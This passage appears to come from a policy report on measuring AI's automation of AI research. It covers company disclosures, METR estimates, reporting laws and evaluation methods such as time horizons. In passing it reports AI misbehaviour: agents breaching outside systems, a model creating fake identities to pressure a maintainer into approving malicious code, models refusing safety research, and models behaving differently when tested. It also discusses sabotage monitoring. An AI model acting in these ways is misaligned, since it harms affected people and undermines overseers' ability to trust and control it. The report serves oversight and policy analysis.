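Self-acceleration would be less dangerous if the new capabilities were useful only for AI research. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from broad ones, which are useful in the wider economy. Narrow capabilities might accelerate without broad ones, because a computer can quickly check whether a program runs faster but not whether a new drug is safe. Toner and colleagues suggest tracking whether AI systems need fewer examples to learn a new task as research becomes more automated. If they do, their research skill would be more likely to carry over to other fields.

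Cybersecurity is an exception, because it draws on many of the same coding skills. OpenAI's unreleased models had attacked outside services by July 2026, so a government can't assume that narrow progress would be harmless.

Self-acceleration could weaken or strengthen oversight. IFP argues that serious harm becomes more likely if models improve much faster than companies' methods of monitoring and controlling them. Automated researchers could also improve those methods, and Anthropic's models have already done well on one open safety problem. Much depends on what companies ask the systems to work on and how much checking they are willing to wait for. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers in August and September 2025. One professor expected that once people became the bottleneck,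 "the companies will try to remove the humans, by all means."

### Four pictures that start out alike

Toner and colleagues found that participants in the CSET workshop often talked past each other because they had different pictures of how automation would proceed. Each picture has implications for what early data should show:

| Picture | How automation proceeds | What early data should show |
|---|---|---|
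| Explosion | AI does a growing share of research, and faster progress removes each obstacle | Automation rises and capability gains get faster |
| Fizzle | AI does a growing share of research, but further gains become too hard to find | Automation rises while capability gains get slower |
| Amdahl's law | AI takes over some tasks, such as coding, but others remain out of reach | Rapid gains on some tasks and little movement on the rest |
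| Expanding pie | Progress keeps requiring new kinds of human work | People change what they do but remain essential, even if progress is rapid |

In all four, AI would at first do more of the work and researchers would get more done. Even the explosion may begin with a productivity boost of only about 20%. A temporary spurt could also look like an explosion. Suppose that training a model involves two processes that use equal amounts of computing power, and AI is good at improving only one. Progress would be rapid for a while, but even if that process no longer needed any computing power, training would still need half as much as before.

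The workshop's most discouraging finding was that each camp can explain away contrary evidence. This applies to AI's successes as well as its failures. If AI takes over more research tasks, people who expect rapid progress will say that this speeds up the automation of the remaining tasks. People who expect a plateau can reply that AI is taking over the tasks that are easiest to describe and check, so it is only reaching the next obstacle sooner. Both interpretations are reasonable, since a serious bottleneck that nobody has seen yet may not exist or may not have started to matter.

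Field and colleagues found a similar pattern. Most of their interviewees expected AI to progress from coding assistant to autonomous developer, but they disagreed about what would happen after that. Academics were more skeptical of explosive growth than researchers at the leading companies were. The sample was small and partly self-selected, since only 25 of the 182 people invited accepted. Still, if the two groups disagree only about a stage that nobody has observed, more data about the earlier stages may not resolve their disagreement.

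Experiments might help more than further observation. Ho and Whitfill (2025) conclude in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that existing claims rest on weak data and flawed models, and that targeted experiments are the best way to make progress. For example, a company could give similar research teams different amounts of computing power and compare what they discover. This would directly test whether compute is a bottleneck, although a result from human teams might not hold for a million AI researchers.

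### Which answers would change the choice?

An unknown about self-acceleration is worth measuring if at least one plausible answer would move the probability of danger across the decision threshold, and if that answer would arrive in time for a government to act on it. The expected value of partial perfect information (EVPPI) captures the first condition.

For illustration, suppose the probability of an explosion really is 49%. Suppose an explosion would be dangerous in one case out of five, whether it would be dangerous is independent of whether it happens, and slower progress is safe. The probability of danger is then 9.8%, close to the 10% in the earlier example. With the same losses and 12.5% threshold, the government would carry on.

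| What the government learns exactly | EVPPI |
|---|---|
| Whether an explosion would be dangerous | 5.8 |
| Whether an explosion will happen | 2.9 |
| The rate of efficiency progress | At least 0.7 |
| The growth rate of the tasks AI can complete | About 0 |

The probability of danger would rise to 49% if the government learned that an explosion would be dangerous, and to 20% if it learned only that an explosion was coming. It would restrict in either case, but restricting would prevent a much larger expected loss in the first.

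Tadepalli finds that an explosion occurs in 85% of the fifth of runs with the fastest efficiency progress, which would put the probability of danger in those cases at 17%, enough to change the decision. Growth in the length of tasks AI can complete explains almost none of the variation between runs, so learning that growth rate exactly would leave the government well below its threshold.

The one-in-five figure is invented, and the order depends on it. A government that thought an explosion would probably be dangerous would gain more from learning whether one was coming.

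The value of an answer also depends on whether anyone can get it in time. The six unknowns could reasonably be ranked as follows, with 1 the highest:

| Unknown | Relevance to the decision | Ease of observing in time |
|---|---|---|
| Whether oversight keeps up | 1 | 6 |
| Returns to research | 2 | 3 |
| Whether scarce compute holds progress back | 3 | 5 |
| How much automation speeds up capability | 4 | 2 |
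| Whether research skill carries over | 5 | 4 |
| How much research AI does | 6 | 1 |

Oversight is the most relevant unknown because it most affects whether an intelligence explosion would be dangerous. It is also the hardest to observe, because success in supervising today's models is weak evidence about supervising much more capable ones, and people might not notice the worst failures.

Returns to research are the most useful unknown to study because they help show whether self-acceleration would lead to an explosion or fizzle out, and evidence about them is available before full automation. The main obstacle is that outsiders have to guess at figures the companies already have, such as the computing power behind recent models. How much limited computing power would slow progress matters almost as much, but past data come from a period when research labor was scarce, and automation would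 make it abundant.

Any current speed-up should become clearer as more models appear, but it is less relevant to the decision because a modest speed-up now could be followed by either an explosion or a plateau. Researchers can partly test whether research skill carries over by using existing models, but a favorable answer would still leave the danger of cyberattacks.

The share of research that AI does is the easiest to observe, since companies can count the tasks they delegate. It ranks last for relevance because it rises in all four pictures, though it could still help a government judge how much time it has left. Even this share may become harder for outsiders to observe. Of the 20 researchers who gave Field and colleagues a clear answer, half expected companies to keep research-capable models for internal use, and a fifth expected public release.

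## What would mandatory reporting tell a government?

The share of AI research that AI does is hard to observe from outside a company but fairly easy to count from inside. Anthropic argues in *When AI builds itself* that public benchmarks can show what a model can do, but that finding out how much it is speeding up AI development takes direct evidence from within the companies. Mandatory reporting would give a government this evidence regularly, including the parts a company would rather not publish. Some companies already release a little of it, and those releases show that the usefulness of reporting depends a lot on what a government asks for.

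### What companies already disclose

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed tracking how much research AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents and how the company divides its computing power. Anthropic estimated that its model Claude led 26% of the company's research and development in August (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*), up from under 1% in February. People supervised the work, and the estimate relied on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

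Google DeepMind gave a calmer account the next month, reporting no significant speed-up in its own AI progress even though AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). Its internal index of capabilities had risen at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. But in an interview published on November 29, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains, The News International reported. Both statements could be true if progress would have slowed without AI's help. Still, officials who read only one statement would get very different impressions depending on which one they read.

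OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, published in November 2026, uses yet another set of measures. It covers how much OpenAI's staff use AI agents, how that usage compares with the cost of human labor, how researchers spend their time, how many experiments they run and how many lines of code they change.

Anthropic's 26% and Google DeepMind's 12% can't be meaningfully compared, so they don't show that Anthropic is twice as automated. Anthropic rated who led the work across all of research and development. Google DeepMind counted the code changes that needed no human, but code changes are only part of the work and vary greatly in importance. Anthropic's figure could also change if the company changed the rating model or its instructions, even if the research stayed the same. Each company also chose what to measure and when to publish it.

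The share of work Claude does also doesn't translate directly into a speed-up. By Amdahl's law, if Claude did 26% of the work instantly and contributed nothing to the rest, Anthropic's research labor would become about 1.35 times as productive (1 / (1 − 0.26)). The true effect could be larger, because Claude also helps with work that people lead, or smaller if people spend much of the saved time checking Claude's work.

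The best evidence so far comes from giving outsiders access to a company. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their earlier pace. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks on the work, held about 15 interviews, and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI usage. Scores on Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capabilities index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

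Other reasonable ways of analyzing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR suggests this figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its recent rise, or because its models are less closely tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are.

Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR also tentatively estimated that AI assistance caused about 80% of the current acceleration. If the pace has doubled, progress without AI's help would be running at about 1.2 times the old rate. This is much closer to what a government needs than a count of AI-written code. But METR needed unusual access to produce it, and its estimates of the pace still range from a slight acceleration to a near-tripling.

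### Why activity is a poor guide to progress

Many of the figures that companies find easiest to report measure activity, such as code written, or rely on employees' impressions of how much time AI saves them, and both kinds can be badly wrong.

The best-known demonstration, now dated, is *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), a randomized trial for METR. In it, 16 experienced programmers completed 246 tasks on software projects they already knew well, with AI allowed or forbidden at random for each task. The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%, but they took 19% longer when they could use AI.

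Those tools are long out of date, and METR's follow-up in February 2026 suggested a speedup instead. Programmers who returned from the original trial took about 18% less time with AI, and new recruits about 4% less, though both results were statistically compatible with no effect. The true gains were probably larger, because many programmers had stopped submitting tasks they didn't want to do without AI, which removed some of the cases where it would have helped most. METR decided to redesign the experiment.

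The original finding about speed is therefore weak evidence about today's models, but the finding about self-assessment still matters. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and concluded that the company's staff survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. METR cited the survey's small sample, its coarse questions and their framing, and METR's own earlier research on how poorly people judge such effects.

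Even accurate counts of activity can mislead. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026). Downloads did not rise to match. With a 180% increase in activity, each release involved more than twice as much activity as before.

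The same gap probably exists inside AI companies. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged in May 2026. State of AI's *No, 80% of Anthropic's Engineers Haven't Moved to Agents* (2026) distinguishes this figure from the share of engineers who have moved to agents. Anthropic had also reported an eightfold rise in code output, but called this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the true gain, and the median answer in a staff poll was about fourfold. Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026) reports that by the third quarter, daily code per engineer was more than 45 times its 2024 level. METR's estimate of how much capability gains have sped up is far lower.

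A post by Kwa, the METR researcher behind the automation forecast described earlier, prompted a discussion of what a jump in code output implies for research. Suppose researchers spent half their time coding and half on other work, and progress needs the two in fixed proportion. If coding became instant, they could spend all their time on the other work, so the pace of research would double, and so would the amount of useful code. Any further increase in code would have to be waste or a substitute for other work, such as trying more ideas instead of thinking harder about which to try. Kwa's own model is more favorable to a large research speed-up, although he notes that others at METR disagree with it.

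People are spending more of their time on the work that AI does not do. The Decoder reports that human review of code has become the bottleneck at Anthropic. If companies reported only the volume of code they produced, a government would see a large acceleration but not learn that human review was limiting it.

### What a useful report would contain

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 metrics. The table covers 13 of them, with the paper's ratings for difficulty and sensitivity. It leaves out the distribution of computing power across activities, which belongs with compute disclosure.

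| What the company would report | Difficulty of collecting | Commercial sensitivity | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's scores on research tasks | Low | Low | Leads |
| Trials comparing AI, people and mixed teams | Moderate | Low to moderate | Leads |
| Share of planted sabotage that oversight catches | Moderate to high | Low to moderate | Can lead |
| Tests for misaligned behavior | Low | Low to moderate | Can lead |
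| Yearly fall in the compute needed for a given result | Low to moderate | Low to moderate | Trails |
| Staff views on AI use and time saved | Low | Low | Trails |
| AI's role in high-stakes decisions | Moderate to high | High | Trails |
| How researchers spend their time | Moderate | Low to moderate | Trails |
| Defects in AI-generated work, by level of review | Moderate to high | Moderate to high | Trails |
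| Attempts by AI to subvert research | Moderate to high | Moderate to high | Trails |
| Number and performance of researchers | Low to moderate | Moderate to high | Trails |
| Compute's share of research spending | Low | Moderate | Trails |
| What AI may do without human approval | Low to moderate | Moderate to high | Can lead |

Chan and colleagues call the first two metrics leading indicators, because a model has to be capable of a task before a company can delegate it. They warn that many of the others record automation that has already happened. The remaining entries under "Timing" are inferences from how each metric works. For example, a list of permissions can change before AI takes the actions it allows.

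Several of these metrics could indicate how far automation has gone, but they can also change for other reasons. Compute's share of spending should rise as AI replaces staff, though it also rises when a company pays for a larger training run or when chips become more expensive. Headcount should eventually fall, but a company close to full automation might still be hiring, because people may become more valuable while they do the work that AI can't. Data from software that tracks how researchers spend their day would be less ambiguous, since a shift from writing code to directing and reviewing AI would be strong evidence of automation. Collecting it would also raise privacy concerns.

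The fall in the compute needed for a given result is the metric closest to the returns to research, the most useful unknown to study. It measures progress instead of activity. It can't show by itself whether AI caused the improvement, and a company might have to train extra models to measure it properly. A government would learn more by combining it with data on headcount and time use, because faster efficiency gains from the same number of researchers would be hard to explain without automation.

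Reporting could be most valuable on oversight, the unknown that matters most to the decision and is hardest to observe from outside. A company could add a short survey to its existing approval process for large training runs, asking whether AI proposed the options, supplied the analysis or made a recommendation that people adopted almost unchanged. It could also sample AI-generated code and experimental analyses, record how closely a person reviewed each one, and track how many turned out to have defects and how long those took to find. If AI was playing a larger part in major decisions while defects in its work were becoming more common, a government would have reason to worry even if neither trend was alarming by itself.

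The number of reported attempts by AI systems to sabotage experiments or hide misbehavior is harder to interpret. A rise could mean that the systems had become less trustworthy or that the company had become better at catching them, and a count of zero could mean that nothing happened or that nobody noticed. The company could help distinguish these possibilities by instructing a model to attempt sabotage and measuring how often its monitoring catches the attempts. Three reported incidents are much more reassuring from a company that catches 90% of these test attempts than from one that catches 20%.

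Chan and colleagues suggest that companies report confidentially to government on AI's role in high-stakes decisions, subversion incidents, the compute breakdown and compute's share of spending, perhaps with only industry-wide totals made public. A legal duty would add most here, because companies have little reason to volunteer information such as how often their models tried to deceive them. A government would get much of the information on research task scores anyway, since companies with good scores already publish them for marketing.

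Even accurate reports would also be hard to interpret if they gave only the percentage of research that was automated. Under Amdahl's law with no other bottleneck, going from 10% to 11% automation makes research labor about 1% more productive, while going from 98% to 99% doubles its productivity. A one-point change in a quarterly report could therefore be trivial or very important, and the most important changes would come late. Reports would be more useful if they described which tasks people still do and how quickly that list was shrinking.

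### What the law requires now

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies its strictest requirements to companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. Each company must publish a framework that explains, among other things, how it manages catastrophic risk from the internal use of its models. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of its assessments of that risk every three months, unless the company sets another reasonable schedule. It must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

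New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and due to take effect on January 1, 2027, gives large developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. The European Union's Code of Practice is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the binding AI Act. Signatories agree to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office within 2 to 15 days, depending on the kind of harm.

These rules mainly cover hazards and accidents, not research automation. SB 53 comes closest because it covers internal use, but a company could assess the risk from its internal models without reporting whether they do 5% or 95% of its research. Toner and colleagues point out that the EU's AI Act may not apply to internal deployment outside the EU, where the leading American companies do much of their work.

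### Quarterly reports on automation

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a US advocacy group, has proposed a rule to obtain the missing information. The proposal is a blueprint that has not yet become a bill. DiMolfetta (2026) reported it in October, in *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*, while a federal task force under Jay Clayton was shaping the government's relationship with AI developers.

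ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* proposes reporting rules for AI developers modeled on US securities law, which requires public companies to file quarterly accounts and to report major events in between. Developers would file quarterly disclosures on the automation of their research, and an additional report within four business days of discovering a material change. The rules would apply only to companies that had trained, or begun to train, a model with at least 10^26 operations and had spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. One reason ARI gives for the proposal is that the reports would provide evidence on whether automation leads to runaway acceleration or stalls.

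The filings would rely on measures that an auditor could check, such as the share of computing power that goes to autonomous work. Companies' own estimates, such as how many hours of human research the AI had replaced, would only supplement them. Giving priority to auditable measures seems right, given how badly programmers judged their own speed in METR's trial.

Each filing would also describe human oversight, including the share of autonomous outputs that a person examined. Oversight would count as meaningful only if people could intervene before the company built on the AI's work, had time to assess that work properly given its volume and speed, and had enough information to verify that the system was safe. A company that reported reviewing every output but gave each reviewer thousands a day would not meet these conditions.

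The reports would be confidential, except for public summaries on safety, evaluation and oversight. Companies would face penalties for knowingly false statements, but not for correcting honest mistakes or for truthful disclosures alone. Protecting truthful disclosures is important for the quality of the information, but companies would still have their main incentive to hide bad news, because a truthful report might lead the government to restrict them. Promising never to act on the reports would remove that incentive, but it would also make the reports useless to the government.

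Companies already have much of the information. They track research spending for budgets and taxes, keep personnel records and plan their use of chips months ahead, so compiling those figures should cost little compared with developing a frontier model. The more revealing measures, such as defect tracking and the detection of subversion, would need new systems. Checking the results also takes staff time. METR spent about 27 staff-weeks on a single assessment at Anthropic. A regulator would need considerably more to examine several companies every quarter, but this would still cost little compared with a needless pause.

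### Can a government trust the reports?

The Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, rightly objects that key terms lack agreed definitions. Reasonable people can disagree about whether AI "led" a project, whether a flawed scientific analysis counts as a defect, and whether a model that ignored an instruction was subverting its developer or had misunderstood. ARI also sets no numerical threshold for a "material" change.

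Poor definitions weaken comparisons between companies more than comparisons of one company with its own past. If Anthropic had kept the same method, a rise from under 1% to 26% in six months would be informative even if no other company defined "led" the same way. A government could require companies to keep their methods fixed and to recalculate earlier figures after any change in method. Chan and colleagues also suggest that companies hire outside organizations to collect the data under standard procedures.

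Firms can also distort what they report, likely in a direction that depends on the audience. A company has a reason to exaggerate its automation when it wants to impress investors, and to understate it when reporting to an agency that might slow the company down. Chan and colleagues warn of understatement for this reason.

A company can shade a report without saying anything false. Anthropic's public risk report of August 2026 said that AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast, according to the summary in Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version, which METR also saw, put the central estimate just below two and considered that more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated from figures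 in the private version that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

The public statement was defensible, but it left out how close the estimate was to a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy, which is defined in terms of fitting two years of past progress into one. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. A reporting rule should therefore require companies to report their estimates with ranges, and not only whether they are above or below a threshold.

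The effect of shading on a report's value depends on which alarms it suppresses. In the earlier example, the prior probability of a real danger is 10%, restricting a real danger gains 70 units, and restricting needlessly loses 10.

| How companies report | Sensitivity | False-alarm rate | EVSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honestly | 70% | 20% | 3.1 |
| They suppress half of all alarms | 35% | 10% | 1.55 |
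| They suppress half of the true alarms only | 35% | 20% | 0.65 |
| They suppress three-quarters of the true alarms only | 17.5% | 20% | 0 |

If companies suppress alarms regardless of whether they are true, the information loses value in proportion to the share suppressed, but an alarm that gets through is as strong evidence as before. Suppressing mainly the true alarms does far more damage. This is also plausible, because a company whose research really is in runaway acceleration has the most to lose from government intervention. In the third case, an audit that restored honest reporting would be worth 2.45 units, nearly four times as much as the unaudited reports.

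Audits require access to evidence, and Anthropic redacted the majority of what METR found most informative. The company said it was protecting confidential information that could help other developers move faster. That concern is reasonable for a public document, and it is an argument for letting a government see the material in confidence. However, METR also found that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers were unsure how to put it together. Full access would reduce slanted reporting, but officials would still have to judge what the evidence means.

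Employees are another check. Toner and colleagues note that most whistleblower protections cover illegal conduct, so they might not help someone who wanted to reveal an alarming but lawful acceleration. A reporting duty would make it unlawful to hide the acceleration from the government, so existing protections should cover more such cases. SB 53 also has protections specifically for employees of frontier companies.

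The remaining objection is that legal duties could discourage the informal sharing that Toner and colleagues heard about from workshop participants with government experience. If so, a reporting rule's value is only what it adds beyond the information the government would get informally. Suppose informal conversations already provide a signal with a sensitivity of 50% and a false-alarm rate of 15%, worth 2.15 units. A rule that replaced them with honest reports would add about 0.95 units. If the reports instead omitted half of the true alarms, the government would be 1.5 units worse off than with no rule.

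Several measures could reduce that risk. Toner and colleagues suggest that officials also use informal requests, invited testimony and voluntary partnerships, and that companies give detailed information to the government while publishing less. A law could set a minimum for what companies must report and leave officials free to ask for more. It could also let regulators choose the exact measures, as ARI proposes, so that outdated questions don't remain in statute. However, a company can stop sharing information informally whenever the news becomes embarrassing.

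### What late notice costs

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the Australian government did not find out until September. The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

The delay mattered even though the Medicare breach had only minor effects. For about three months, Australian officials could not investigate it, check whether the same agent had entered other systems or warn anyone else who might be exposed. Because they did not know about the breach, they were also more likely to see the July attack by OpenAI's unreleased models on Hugging Face and other services as a one-off rather than part of a possible pattern.

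The same delay also makes a report more out of date when progress is faster. If a company's models are improving at twice their former pace, as METR estimates for Anthropic, a report three months late is as out of date as one six months late would have been before.

The existing deadlines might not have helped. SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident largely depends on death, bodily injury or a catastrophic risk, so a breach with minor effects would probably not qualify. Even if it did, the notice would go to California officials, who have no general duty to pass it on to Australia. A country that wants to learn promptly what foreign AI systems do to its public services needs its own reporting rule or an agreement with the governments that receive the reports.

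Such a rule should cover some incidents that do little damage, so that a government can learn from them before a worse one happens. But if companies had to report every odd action by an AI agent, the false-alarm rate would rise and officials would struggle to find the cases that mattered. Unauthorized access to an outside system is a sensible threshold for reporting, since it is fairly easy to define and the victim often has no other way of finding out that an AI system was responsible.

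## What would government evaluations tell it?

A government that relies on company reports learns only what companies measure and choose to share. In an evaluation, officials set the tasks and score the results themselves. An evaluation can also give earlier warning than most reported figures. But it measures what a model can do in a test, which is only part of what determines how fast research is going.

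### How an evaluation works

Evaluators begin by choosing tasks. The best-documented procedure is in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, which mostly uses tasks from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each task has clear instructions and a result that a computer can score.

To get the model's best performance, the evaluators then connect it to a scaffold, software that lets it use tools and work through many steps. They use a small practice set to fix failures unrelated to the model's ability. In the main test, METR gives the model six attempts at each task, for a total of about 1,000 runs. Reviewers look for runs in which the model cheated, for example by exploiting a flaw in the scoring, and check that it had a large enough computing budget. The process usually takes at least one to two weeks.

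For comparison, METR pays skilled professionals, who average about five years' experience, to attempt most of the same tasks. Like new hires, they start without background on the project, so they probably take longer than an employee who already knows it. A "two-hour task" may therefore take a company researcher less than two hours.

The hardest step is inferring real use from the scores. Testing people and AI together can make that inference safer, as in METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026). METR randomly assigned participants to work with one of two Anthropic models, Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5, and gave them eight hours to speed up a program that fine-tunes a model. The Fable 5 group matched the Opus 4.6 group's eight-hour result in about 4.4 hours, which is about 1.8 times as fast.

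Everyone worked on the same task, so participants couldn't withhold tasks they didn't want to do without AI, as programmers had in METR's earlier trial. But this was a pilot with only one task and an easily measured goal. It also shows how much a better model helps, not how much AI helps compared with working without it.

### From engineering to strategy

Toner and colleagues arrange AI research tasks in rough order of difficulty. The tests thin out toward the top:

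| Kind of work | Examples | Public tests |
|---|---|---|
| Engineering | Writing and debugging code, managing computing clusters | Several |
| Experiments | Building an experiment, gathering data, analyzing results | A few |
| Ideas | Proposing experiments, working out what the results mean | None known in January 2026, early attempts since |
| Strategy | Setting direction, choosing priorities, running a research program | None known in January 2026 |

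This gap matters because full automation requires all four kinds of work. Toner and colleagues warn that there may be little evidence about the top two until shortly before full automation. They suggest watching how quickly models progress through the easier kinds. That would provide some evidence, but a model that moved quickly from engineering to experiments could still get stuck on ideas.

Models have had mixed results on early tests of ideas and judgment. According to IFP, Anthropic found that over eight months its models rapidly became proficient at open-ended problems from its own technical staff that require choosing among several approaches. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes METR's November update, which added tasks that require judgment. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered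 none of their evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

These results may be compatible, because Anthropic's staff had already decided which problems were worth solving, while METR asked the models to work out what was worth measuring. If that explains the difference, people are still better at choosing what to study, which is the part of research that matters most for full automation.

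Better tests of strategy would be hard to build, because a realistic one would need a company's code, data and records of past experiments. Most of this material is confidential, and if an evaluator used public material instead, the model might have seen it in training. A government that wants to test models on the hardest kinds of research will probably need the companies' help.

### Time horizons

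The most widely used measure of progress is the time horizon, which METR introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). A model's 50% time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model is expected to complete half the time. It describes the difficulty of the tasks rather than how long the model can work alone. Models are usually several times faster than people at the tasks they complete.

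To estimate it, METR fits a curve of this form to each model's results:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^k)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the 50% time horizon, and k controls how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. If h were 40 hours and k were 1, the model would have an 83% chance of completing an eight-hour task and a 20% chance of completing a 160-hour one. Its 80% time horizon would be ten hours.

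*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the latest measured horizon is about a human work week, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra among others, and that the horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months, which is a tenfold increase each year. This is faster than Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, expected. In January, when the longest measured horizon was about five hours, she predicted 24 hours by the end of 2026 and gave only a 20% chance to anything above about 40. By March she had published *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026).

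The horizon's level is much less certain than its trend. Cotra reports that Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours in February, with a wide 95% confidence interval (5.3 to 66 hours) because the test had few tasks long enough to challenge it. METR (2026) explained in March that correcting a single modeling mistake lowered recent models' estimated horizons by up to 20%. METR has since added much longer tasks.

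A blogger's reanalysis, ErnestScribbler's *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), allowed for errors in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which is about four months of progress at the current pace. That error alone could therefore cause a law that imposed restrictions once a model reached, say, a 200-hour horizon to take effect about four months too early or too late.

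Equal proportional increases in an AI's time horizon aren't equally difficult either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) used 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people two minutes are nearly as hard for AI as tasks taking 30 minutes. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

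Even an exact figure would not answer the main question, whether an intelligence explosion follows, because in Tadepalli's model the growth of task length barely predicts it. Time horizons are more useful for estimating how soon AI might be able to do most research tasks, and so how long a government has to prepare.

### What government institutes have published

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) summarizes two years of the institute's testing. In late 2023 the best models completed less than 5% of software tasks that take a person an hour, and by 2025 they completed more than 40%. These are engineering tasks, and the figures are already old.

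The institute's *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) is more relevant to oversight. It placed four frontier models as coding assistants in a simulated AI company and looked for attempts to sabotage safety research. It confirmed none, but two Anthropic models often refused to help with the safety research. Refusals are easier to notice than sabotage, but they could still be a problem if models accelerated other research while declining to work on safety.

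In the United States, CAISI's *Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models* (2025) compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. The gap was largest in software engineering and cybersecurity, where the best American model solved over 20% more tasks than DeepSeek's best. These results help a government judge how much of a lead it would risk by slowing its own companies, but they are little evidence of whether research is accelerating.

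None of these three studies estimates how much AI speeds up research. The best estimates still come from METR. METR (2026) noted in January that it runs its time-horizon tests on Inspect, an open-source evaluation framework that the UK institute developed. A government institute with suitable tasks could use the same software to check METR's results.

Testing powerful models is also risky. Bot Mutiny reports that during a test by the UK institute, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 created fake identities to pressure a real software maintainer into approving malicious code. The institute's investigations found no evidence of real-world harm. Still, a government that tests dangerous abilities needs good containment, and should include the cost of containment in the cost of the information.

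### How a test can miss the danger

One reason an evaluation can miss a real danger is poor set-up. A model given the wrong tools or too little computing power may fail at a task it could do inside the company, where staff know it well and have a strong incentive to get the most out of it.

Tasks missing from the evaluation are a more serious problem. If a model became excellent at choosing research directions, a test of only engineering tasks might show nothing unusual. The result would be especially misleading if officials took it as evidence about research ability in general.

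A government can also test the wrong model. Suppose a company's best internal model is six months ahead of its best public one. With horizons doubling every 3.6 months, the public model's horizon would be about a third as long. The gap would probably be largest during an acceleration, when it would matter most.

Models can also often tell when they are being tested and may behave differently, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026).

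### How a test can raise a false alarm

False alarms come mainly from tests that are cleaner than real work. A researcher's job involves vague goals, colleagues, years of background knowledge and results that are hard to score. METR found that AI agents did worse on messier tasks and scored substantially lower when evaluators judged the work as a whole instead of using automatic scoring.

The difference may be very large. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons projected from benchmarks with figures that OpenAI and Google have published on how AI performs in their own work. At an 80% success rate, the projected horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam's figures imply that in September, the internal 80% horizons were about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

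This comparison has weaknesses. Naam converted scores on Epoch AI's capabilities index into time horizons instead of using METR's direct measurements, and some of the employees' requests may be impossible for anyone to fulfil. But those problems would have to be huge to account for a 33-fold gap.

The gap's implications for policy depend on whether it is stable. If it stayed at 33-fold, real work would trail the benchmarks by about 18 months at the current pace. An alarm from a clean test would then come early, which could help a government that needs time to prepare. But Naam finds that the gap is growing. If that continues, the abilities that set off the alarm might take much longer to appear in real research, and a costly restriction could begin years too soon.

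Saturated benchmarks, on which the best models solve nearly everything, are another source of false alarms. If every new model passes, the benchmark triggers an alarm whether or not the danger is real, so the result can't inform the decision. Saturation can also hide a real danger, because a model slightly better than its predecessor and one vastly better will both score close to 100%.

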